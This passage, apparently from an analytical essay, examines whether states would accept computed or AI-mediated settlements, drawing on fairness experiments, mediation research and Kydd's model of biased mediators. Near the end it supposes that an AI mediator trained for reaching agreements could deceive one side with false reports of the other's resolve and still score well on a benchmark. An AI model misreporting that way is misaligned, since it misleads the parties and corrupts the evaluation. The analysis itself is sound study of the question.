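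Mistakes about sulphur were also less serious than mistakes about missiles would be. If a sulphur ceiling turns out to be too loose, lakes recover more slowly and governments can tighten it in the next protocol. If a missile ceiling turns out to favour one side, the other may not get another treaty in which to correct it. In Cyprus, the one case here that involved soldiers, much of the argument was about whether Turkey would really withdraw them. A computed settlement could have divided land and government posts more evenly, but Greek Cypriots might still have doubted that Turkey would leave.

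The MIT model may be the most useful precedent for A and B, because it calculated the consequences of proposals and left the choice to the delegates. A and B could use the same approach for their inspection quotas. Suppose B has 20 missile sites, hides forbidden missiles at one of them and can't move them, and inspectors visit 10 sites a year at random. The inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the missiles in the first year and a 75% chance within two. With 15 visits a year, the chance within two years is about 94%. Both governments could check this calculation, and neither would have to reveal what it was willing to concede. Their ministers would still have to negotiate how much risk of cheating A should accept.

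## What experiments and comparative studies show about acceptance

The closest evidence on how people react to a computed settlement comes from experiments in which volunteers divided chores and snacks. Research on mediation between governments covers human mediators, who rarely use a formula.

### Chores divided by a formula

Spliddit is a free website, built at Carnegie Mellon University, that divides rent, chores, goods or credit for shared work. Each person privately enters how much they value each item, and an algorithm with proven fairness properties decides who gets what. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (2017), Lee and Baykal asked 55 people in small groups to use it and then rate the result on a seven-point scale.

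The average ratings were about 5, or "somewhat fair", but 30% of participants gave their own share a 4 or less, and 36% gave the whole group's division a 4 or less. Lee and Baykal count all these ratings as less than fair, but 4 is the middle of the scale, so some of these people may have been undecided.

Much of the dissatisfaction came from participants having a different idea of fairness from the one built into the algorithms, which are designed to satisfy people's stated preferences. About two-thirds of the participants thought it essential that everyone get a similar amount. One participant was pleased to have received more than the others but added that "it's also not fair".

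Putting preferences into numbers caused trouble too. Some people used extreme figures to express a strong dislike, for example by saying they would cook ten times to avoid dusting once, and this skewed the division for everybody. Others entered false figures to get what they wanted or to help another member of the group. When dividing goods, everyone had the same total points, even though some people said they hardly cared about the result. Giving A and B 100 points each follows the same convention.

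Nine participants thought the formula was fairer than people because a computer has no interests of its own. Fourteen valued it as a go-between in awkward situations, for example when nobody wanted to say that a teammate had done less work. Hostile delegations have more subjects that are awkward to raise than flatmates do, so this advantage could be larger for them.

In a second experiment, 103 people divided kitchen chores and then did them. Fifty people in 16 groups used Spliddit, while 53 people in 17 groups talked it over for up to ten minutes. Those who talked rated their own share 6 on average, compared with 4.76 for those who used Spliddit. They rated the whole group's division 6, compared with about 4 among Spliddit users.

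The interviews suggest a reason for these large differences. People who had volunteered for a chore did not blame anybody when it turned out to be bad. "I think it was fair, because I volunteered for it," one said. They also assumed that the others were content, since they had agreed to their chores too.

When people judged the division for the whole group, those who said they tended to lead discussions saw the largest advantage in talking, while less influential people rated the two methods about equally. The questionnaire measured personality, not bargaining strength, so this result doesn't show that a great power would dislike a formula more than a small state would. Influence made no difference to how people rated their own share, which suggests that the influential people didn't use discussion to get easier chores.

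In Lee and Baykal's study, people who could program thought the shares the algorithm gave them were, if anything, less fair than other participants thought theirs were, though this difference could be due to chance. Lee and Baykal had expected programmers to trust the algorithm more. A foreign ministry shouldn't assume that even its best mathematicians will support a formula after studying it.

The experiment compared a formula with direct talks, so it did not test a procedural broker. Strangers can usually divide a few chores without help, but A and B would be considering a mediator because direct talks had failed. For them, the relevant comparison is between a computed settlement and the outcome of mediated talks, which might be no agreement.

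Discussion also showed people what the others wanted, which helped them judge whether a division was fair. Spliddit kept that information private. Giving states the same advantage would be hard. The cryptographic methods that would let A and B safely use a formula also hide what each side wants, so they could make a computed settlement less appealing, though easier to verify.

### Letting people change the result

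In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tried to make computed divisions more acceptable. They had 71 people in 23 groups use Spliddit to divide food and drinks, which the participants kept. The algorithm searched for the division with the highest product of everyone's utilities, which is the Nash solution when nobody gets anything without an agreement.

The participants rated the division three times. They first saw only who got what. The researchers then explained the rule step by step and showed them a table of everyone's points and shares. Finally, each person could try other divisions on a screen that recalculated the points, and the group discussed whether to change the result.

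Lee and colleagues report the ratings separately for people who initially thought the result was fair and people who did not. These averages combine the two groups, weighted by size.

| Rating out of 7 | First result | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Whole group's division | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Explaining the division had almost no effect on average because it moved people in opposite directions. Some had felt sorry for a person with an unappealing snack, then saw in the table that the person had asked for it. Others had been happy with their own share until they saw that it gave them far more points than someone else got.

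The survey did not separate the explanation of the rule from the table of results. In interviews, though, participants said that understanding the rule did not by itself make them trust the algorithm or think its result fair. One man raised no objection when he read that the algorithm maximised a product, as the Nash rule does. After seeing the shares it produced, he said he would have preferred a smaller gap between the highest and lowest scores, even if the scores were lower, which is closer to the egalitarian rule.

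That is a problem for the idea that governments should choose a formula before they know whom it will help. A government may sincerely agree to a rule and later find the result unfair. To reduce this risk, A and B could apply a rule to twenty invented disputes before adopting it, including some with very lopsided results, and see whether they could accept every result.

The chance to change the division raised the ratings most, though only five of the 23 groups did so. Many people looked for a better division and couldn't find one, which persuaded them that the algorithm had done a reasonable job. Among those who had liked their own share from the start, the average rating fell from 6.50 to 5.89 after the explanation, then rose back to 6.48 after the chance to make changes. Among those who had been less satisfied, it rose from 3.56 to 4.04 and then to 5.22.

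Part of the rise among dissatisfied people may be a statistical effect, since people selected for giving a low rating are likely to give a somewhat higher one next time. But that can't explain why the average for all 71 people rose. A more serious problem is that the last stage combined a conversation with the power to change the result, so either could have caused the rise. Many participants said the conversation mattered because they learned why someone wanted a particular item. One said that things began to feel fair because "there's people behind the words". The study also had no comparison group that only answered the survey three times.

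The mediator between A and B should treat a computed settlement as a draft that the delegations can change together. It would send both sides the Nash solution, worth 65 points to A and 64 to B, and each delegation would score alternatives using its own private points. If A proposed giving B 70% of the inspection issue instead of 80%, A would see a gain of 2.5 points, but B would see a loss of 3 and refuse. A would at least learn that this concession was not an easy one for B to make.

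If the submitted figures are right, no change to the computed draft can benefit both states. They would therefore agree on a change only when the figures had missed something, such as a submarine base that nobody had listed as an issue. Allowing joint changes does little harm in theory, but in practice A might refuse to sign until B agreed to reopen inspections, which would start a new round of bargaining. A rule that the draft stands unless both states want to change it would reduce that risk, although either could still walk out.

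Displaying the scores can also make a draft too hard to change. In one group that was dividing food, a person offered an item to someone who wanted it more. A third member pointed out how much this would lower the giver's score, the recipient became uncomfortable, and the group kept the original division. Another participant was unhappy with her share but found it hard to complain because everyone could see she had received her second choice. A diplomat whose government had gained 45 points on paper would find it just as hard to explain why the treaty was unacceptable.

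After seeing how the points had led to the shares, several people stopped blaming the algorithm and blamed whoever had entered the points. As one put it, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." If a minister told parliament that the terms came from a neutral rule, as supporters of computed settlements expect ministers to be able to do, the opposition could reply that the minister's own officials had supplied the numbers.

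### A machine that only gives advice

Daniel Druckman, James Druckman and Tatsushi Arai tested something closer to a procedural broker in 2004. Their electronic mediator asked negotiators about the issues, their delegation and the talks so far, and used their answers to calculate how flexible each side was being. It then forecast the likely outcome, such as a compromise or one side giving in, and identified the causes of deadlock. Finally, it gave general advice, such as splitting a complicated issue into parts or trading one issue for another, but did not propose terms.

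The participants represented two invented countries in a seven-issue dispute resembling the conflict that preceded the 2003 war in Iraq. After a first round ended in deadlock, some pairs used the electronic mediator and others spent the same time reflecting. The pairs with the mediator reached significantly more agreements and were happier with the outcome, but they didn't find the mediator more helpful than the other pairs found reflection.

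Other comparisons gave similar results. The electronic mediator led to more agreements on most issues than the same kind of advice on paper, but people who got the advice on paper liked both the process and the outcome better. Pairs who used the electronic mediator together at one computer reached more agreements than pairs with a human mediator, but still rated the human as more helpful. Pairs who used it on separate computers reached as many agreements as those with a human mediator, but fewer that benefited both sides.

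So a machine that sticks to procedure can also be effective without being popular. A and B would probably care more about the treaty than about whether their delegates liked the software. But a delegation that doesn't think the mediator helped has less reason to defend it at home or use it again.

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark studied whether people think a machine is fairer simply because it is a machine. Their 286 participants negotiated in pairs over how to split up a company. A later version of the same program supplied the diagnosis and advice in every mediated session. Some participants received it on a screen, some from a human mediator, and some from a small humanoid robot with a person speaking through it from another room. A control group had no mediator.

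Average satisfaction with the results was 5.1 out of 7 with the robot, 4.8 with the screen, 4.6 with the human and 3.9 with no mediator. The robot also produced the most inventive agreements, possibly because it was so strange to talk to. The type of mediator made no significant difference to whether participants thought it had led them to a fair agreement, although the researchers had expected people to see the machines as fairer because a machine gives fewer clues to age, sex or background.

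These programs were far simpler than a current language model, which can read a draft and suggest a specific trade. Hale and Gratch's 2026 experiment with a language model better reflects present abilities, but it measured agreements and emotions in a shopping dispute, so it does not show whether a government would trust such a mediator. Trust may also depend on who made the model. Participants in Aarhus had no reason to suspect the robot of working for the other side, but B's intelligence service would suspect this from the start of a model built in a country allied to A.

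### Pressure, proposals and help with talking

Beardsley and colleagues compared three styles of mediation in real crises. They found that manipulation (threats and rewards) had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement and did the most to end the crisis. Facilitation did the most to reduce tension over the longer term.

Of the three styles, formulation is the closest to a computed settlement, and it did not have the strongest effect on any of these measures. That is mildly discouraging for a broker that computes settlements, though a style could come a close second on every measure and still be very useful. The formulators in the crisis records were also diplomats who chose what to propose, so a government that rejected their ideas might have distrusted their judgement or motives. A published rule for computing the settlement could avoid part of that problem.

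Experiments suggest that a proposal can influence negotiators without pressure behind it. In 1979 James Wall compared mediators who suggested concessions with mediators who rewarded them. Suggestions had an effect of about 0.30 on the size of the first concessions, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rewards had effects of 0.22 on total concessions and 0.26 on whether the negotiators agreed. These effects are similar in size, but they are on different outcomes, so they don't show that suggestions work better than rewards.

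*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined crisis records with experiments in which people played the parties. In the records, mediated crises ended more often in compromise and agreement, and tended to be followed by a lasting reduction in tension. In the experiments, mediation led to more agreements, shortened the crises and left the parties more satisfied with the outcome. A manipulative mediator got better results than one restricted to facilitation.

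In both the experiments and the historical comparison, then, pressure helped to end crises. The experiments can't test whether peace lasts, because an experimental crisis ends with the session. A review by EBA (2017), a Swedish government committee that evaluates foreign aid, reports that more coercive mediation has brought faster agreements and reductions in violence but has sometimes made peace less durable.

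Suppose state A could get 66 points by walking away, and the only deal on offer is worth 60. A powerful mediator adds military aid worth 10 points, so A signs and gets 70. Three years later, a new government in the mediator's country cancels the aid. The treaty is now worth 60 to A, less than the 66 it could get without it.

An AI mediator without a powerful sponsor would have no aid to offer or withdraw. On this evidence, it would secure fewer agreements than a great power would, though those agreements might last longer because they would depend only on what the two sides wanted. Beardsley and colleagues recommend that mediators use a balance of styles, but such an AI could only combine helping the sides talk with making its own proposals.

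Zartman and Touval (1985) studied cases such as Algeria's mediation between Iran and Iraq in 1975 and between the United States and Iran in 1980 and 1981. They concluded that parties accept a mediator because it can produce an attractive outcome, not because it is neutral. A mediator's leverage comes from the parties' need for a solution, its ability to shift its support from one side to the other, and the payments it can make.

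An AI mediator's only leverage would be the parties' need for a solution. But by searching thoroughly for joint gains, it can make the outcome more attractive without paying anyone. If A and B were about to split every issue evenly, for 50 points each, a mediator that showed them a deal worth 60 and 70 would be offering something many ambassadors would not. This is a reason to let the mediator work on the terms, whether or not anyone admires its impartiality.

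### Which disputes get a mediator

Governments choose whether to accept a mediator, and mediators choose which disputes to take on, so crises with a mediator may have differed from the others before the mediator arrived. This makes it hard to tell what mediation achieves. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, cite a count in which only 30% of crises in records going back to 1918 involved mediation, compared with almost two-thirds of those between 1990 and 1996.

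In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, half are easy and half are hard. Without a mediator, 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones end in agreement. A mediator raises each rate by ten percentage points. If mediators take 40 easy disputes and ten hard ones, 78% of the mediated disputes end in agreement, compared with 32% of the rest, so mediation seems to add 46 points instead of ten. If mediators take 40 hard disputes and ten easy ones, the figures are 42% and 68%, and mediation seems to lower the agreement rate by 26 points.

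*Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley, 2006), a dissertation on how mediation comes about, uses Camp David as an example of a case that was easier than it looked. Egypt and Israel had learned from repeated wars how damaging fighting was. Sadat had already taken the large political risk of visiting Jerusalem in 1977, and neither country wanted to alienate the United States by letting the summit fail. Carter's mediation may have helped a good deal, but both leaders had reasons to settle.

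The war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2002 was at the other extreme. It involved seven states and several rebel groups. African regional organisations, the United Nations, the European Union and Zambia all tried to mediate and failed before South Africa, after several rounds, obtained a lasting agreement. Almost any method would have struggled in this war, so the number of failed attempts does not show that mediation is useless.

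Beardsley found that mediation generally happens when a dispute is manageable enough for success to be likely, or when one side has a devious reason to want talks, such as playing for time. In mediated disputes, the parties tend to choose a more powerful mediator when the bargaining is harder. This makes mediating styles harder to compare. If mediators who can threaten and reward get the worst disputes, tension might return after their agreements because the disputes were worse. Facilitation would then look better for lasting peace than it really is, and manipulation's advantage in getting agreements would be greater than it looks.

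After accounting for this selection, Beardsley still found that mediation helps. It worked best when mediators had large resources and were willing to use all of them, and when the parties were not merely stalling.

Stalling could be a particular problem for an AI mediator. Inviting the American president to mediate uses up goodwill, and wasting his time has consequences. An AI mediator would be available almost immediately at little cost, and nobody would be insulted if the talks produced no agreement. B could agree to three months of mediation while it moved its missiles. The governments could limit this by attaching conditions to the talks, such as a deployment freeze that inspectors can check, but they would have to negotiate those conditions without the mediator or before trusting it.

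Jacob Bercovitch and his colleagues found that 55% of mediation efforts in disputes between states were unsuccessful and only 6% produced a full settlement. Because mediation fails this often, we would learn very little about the formula if the first two governments to try a computed settlement rejected it.

### Fair procedures in trade talks

Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman studied whether fair procedures in international negotiations were associated with more effective agreements. They coded negotiation records for principles of procedural justice, including transparency, fair representation, fair treatment and voluntary agreement, and compared these codes with how effective the resulting agreements were.

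In trade negotiations, more procedural justice went with more effective results. That is encouraging for supporters of a procedural broker.

But trade is only a loose guide to a dispute over missiles, because trading partners usually both want more trade, while A and B may each feel safer when the other is weaker.

Chance is also hard to rule out when a comparison of this kind has few cases. With ten negotiations, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

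The causation could also run the other way. Delegations that expect to reach a good agreement can safely share information and treat each other well. When talks are going badly, they withhold information and accuse each other of cheating. A researcher who codes the records afterwards will find fair procedures alongside good agreements, even if the procedures did nothing to produce them.

The principles describe how governments ran their talks, which covers more than whether a mediator was neutral. A computing broker could satisfy most of the principles by giving both sides the same information about the rule, letting both submit figures, treating the figures alike, and leaving each side free to refuse. Transparency would be the hardest to satisfy, because A would not see B's figures.

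### Would A believe a mediator that wants peace?

In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that an unbiased mediator may be less believable than a biased one when telling one side what it knows about the other's resolve.

Suppose A must choose between accepting (60, 70) and holding out for (85, 40). A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is tough and would reject anything worth less than 70 to it. If A holds out and B is tough, the talks fail and A gets 20. If B is soft, A gets 85. Holding out is worth 65.5 to A on average, which is better than 60, so A holds out and accepts a 30% risk of failure.

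A mediator now privately learns which kind of opponent B is. If B is tough, the mediator should warn A to accept 60. But a mediator that cares only about avoiding failure would give the same warning when B is soft, because the talks are certain to succeed if A gives in. A knows this and ignores the warning, so a mediator with this aim cannot help.

A mediator that wants A to do well has no reason to mislead A. If B is soft, the mediator says so, because it wants A to get 85. If B is tough, it says that too, because it wants A to get 60 instead of 20. A can believe it in both cases, so the talks never fail and A gets 77.5 on average. In Kydd's model, only a mediator on A's side can persuade A to make a concession.

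The statistical evidence suggests the opposite. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) also treats mediation as a way to supply missing information, here the worst deal each side would accept. It finds that mediation aimed at this kind of uncertainty is highly effective, that mediation outperforms other kinds of outside intervention, including coercive ones, and that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones.

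The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Kydd's example, the mediator mediates only once and loses nothing by lying. A real mediator caught exaggerating B's resolve will find it hard to get work again, so it has a reason to be honest even if it cares only about peace. Bias also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. B has to agree to the mediator too, and would be reluctant to tell its secrets to a friend of A. However, the statistics face the same selection problem as before, since parties may turn to a biased great power when nobody else can influence the other side.

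Kydd's argument implies that if developers train or select an AI mediator for reaching agreements, it has the same incentive to exaggerate as a mediator that only wants peace. For example, a model that frightened A with false reports of B's resolve could have done well on Yun and colleagues' benchmark. Governments that knew a model had been trained or selected this way would have good reason to discount its warnings.

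A computing broker can avoid this problem by having no choice about what to report. If the two governments can verify that it applied the agreed rule to the figures they locked in, its preferences and the number of agreements it has brokered don't matter. A procedural broker that never comments on the other side's intentions also avoids the problem, but it gives up one of the most useful things a mediator can do.

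But a computing broker that learns about B only from B can't do what Kydd's mediator does. In the example, the mediator found out independently whether B was tough. If B has to report this itself and knows the mediator will pass it on, a soft B will claim to be tough so that A settles for 60 and B gets 70 instead of 40. Even if the mediator is perfectly honest, A then hears that B is tough whatever the truth is, and goes back to holding out. For A to have reason to believe it, the mediator would need evidence that B didn't control, such as satellite images or trade records, or a rule that left B worse off if it lied.
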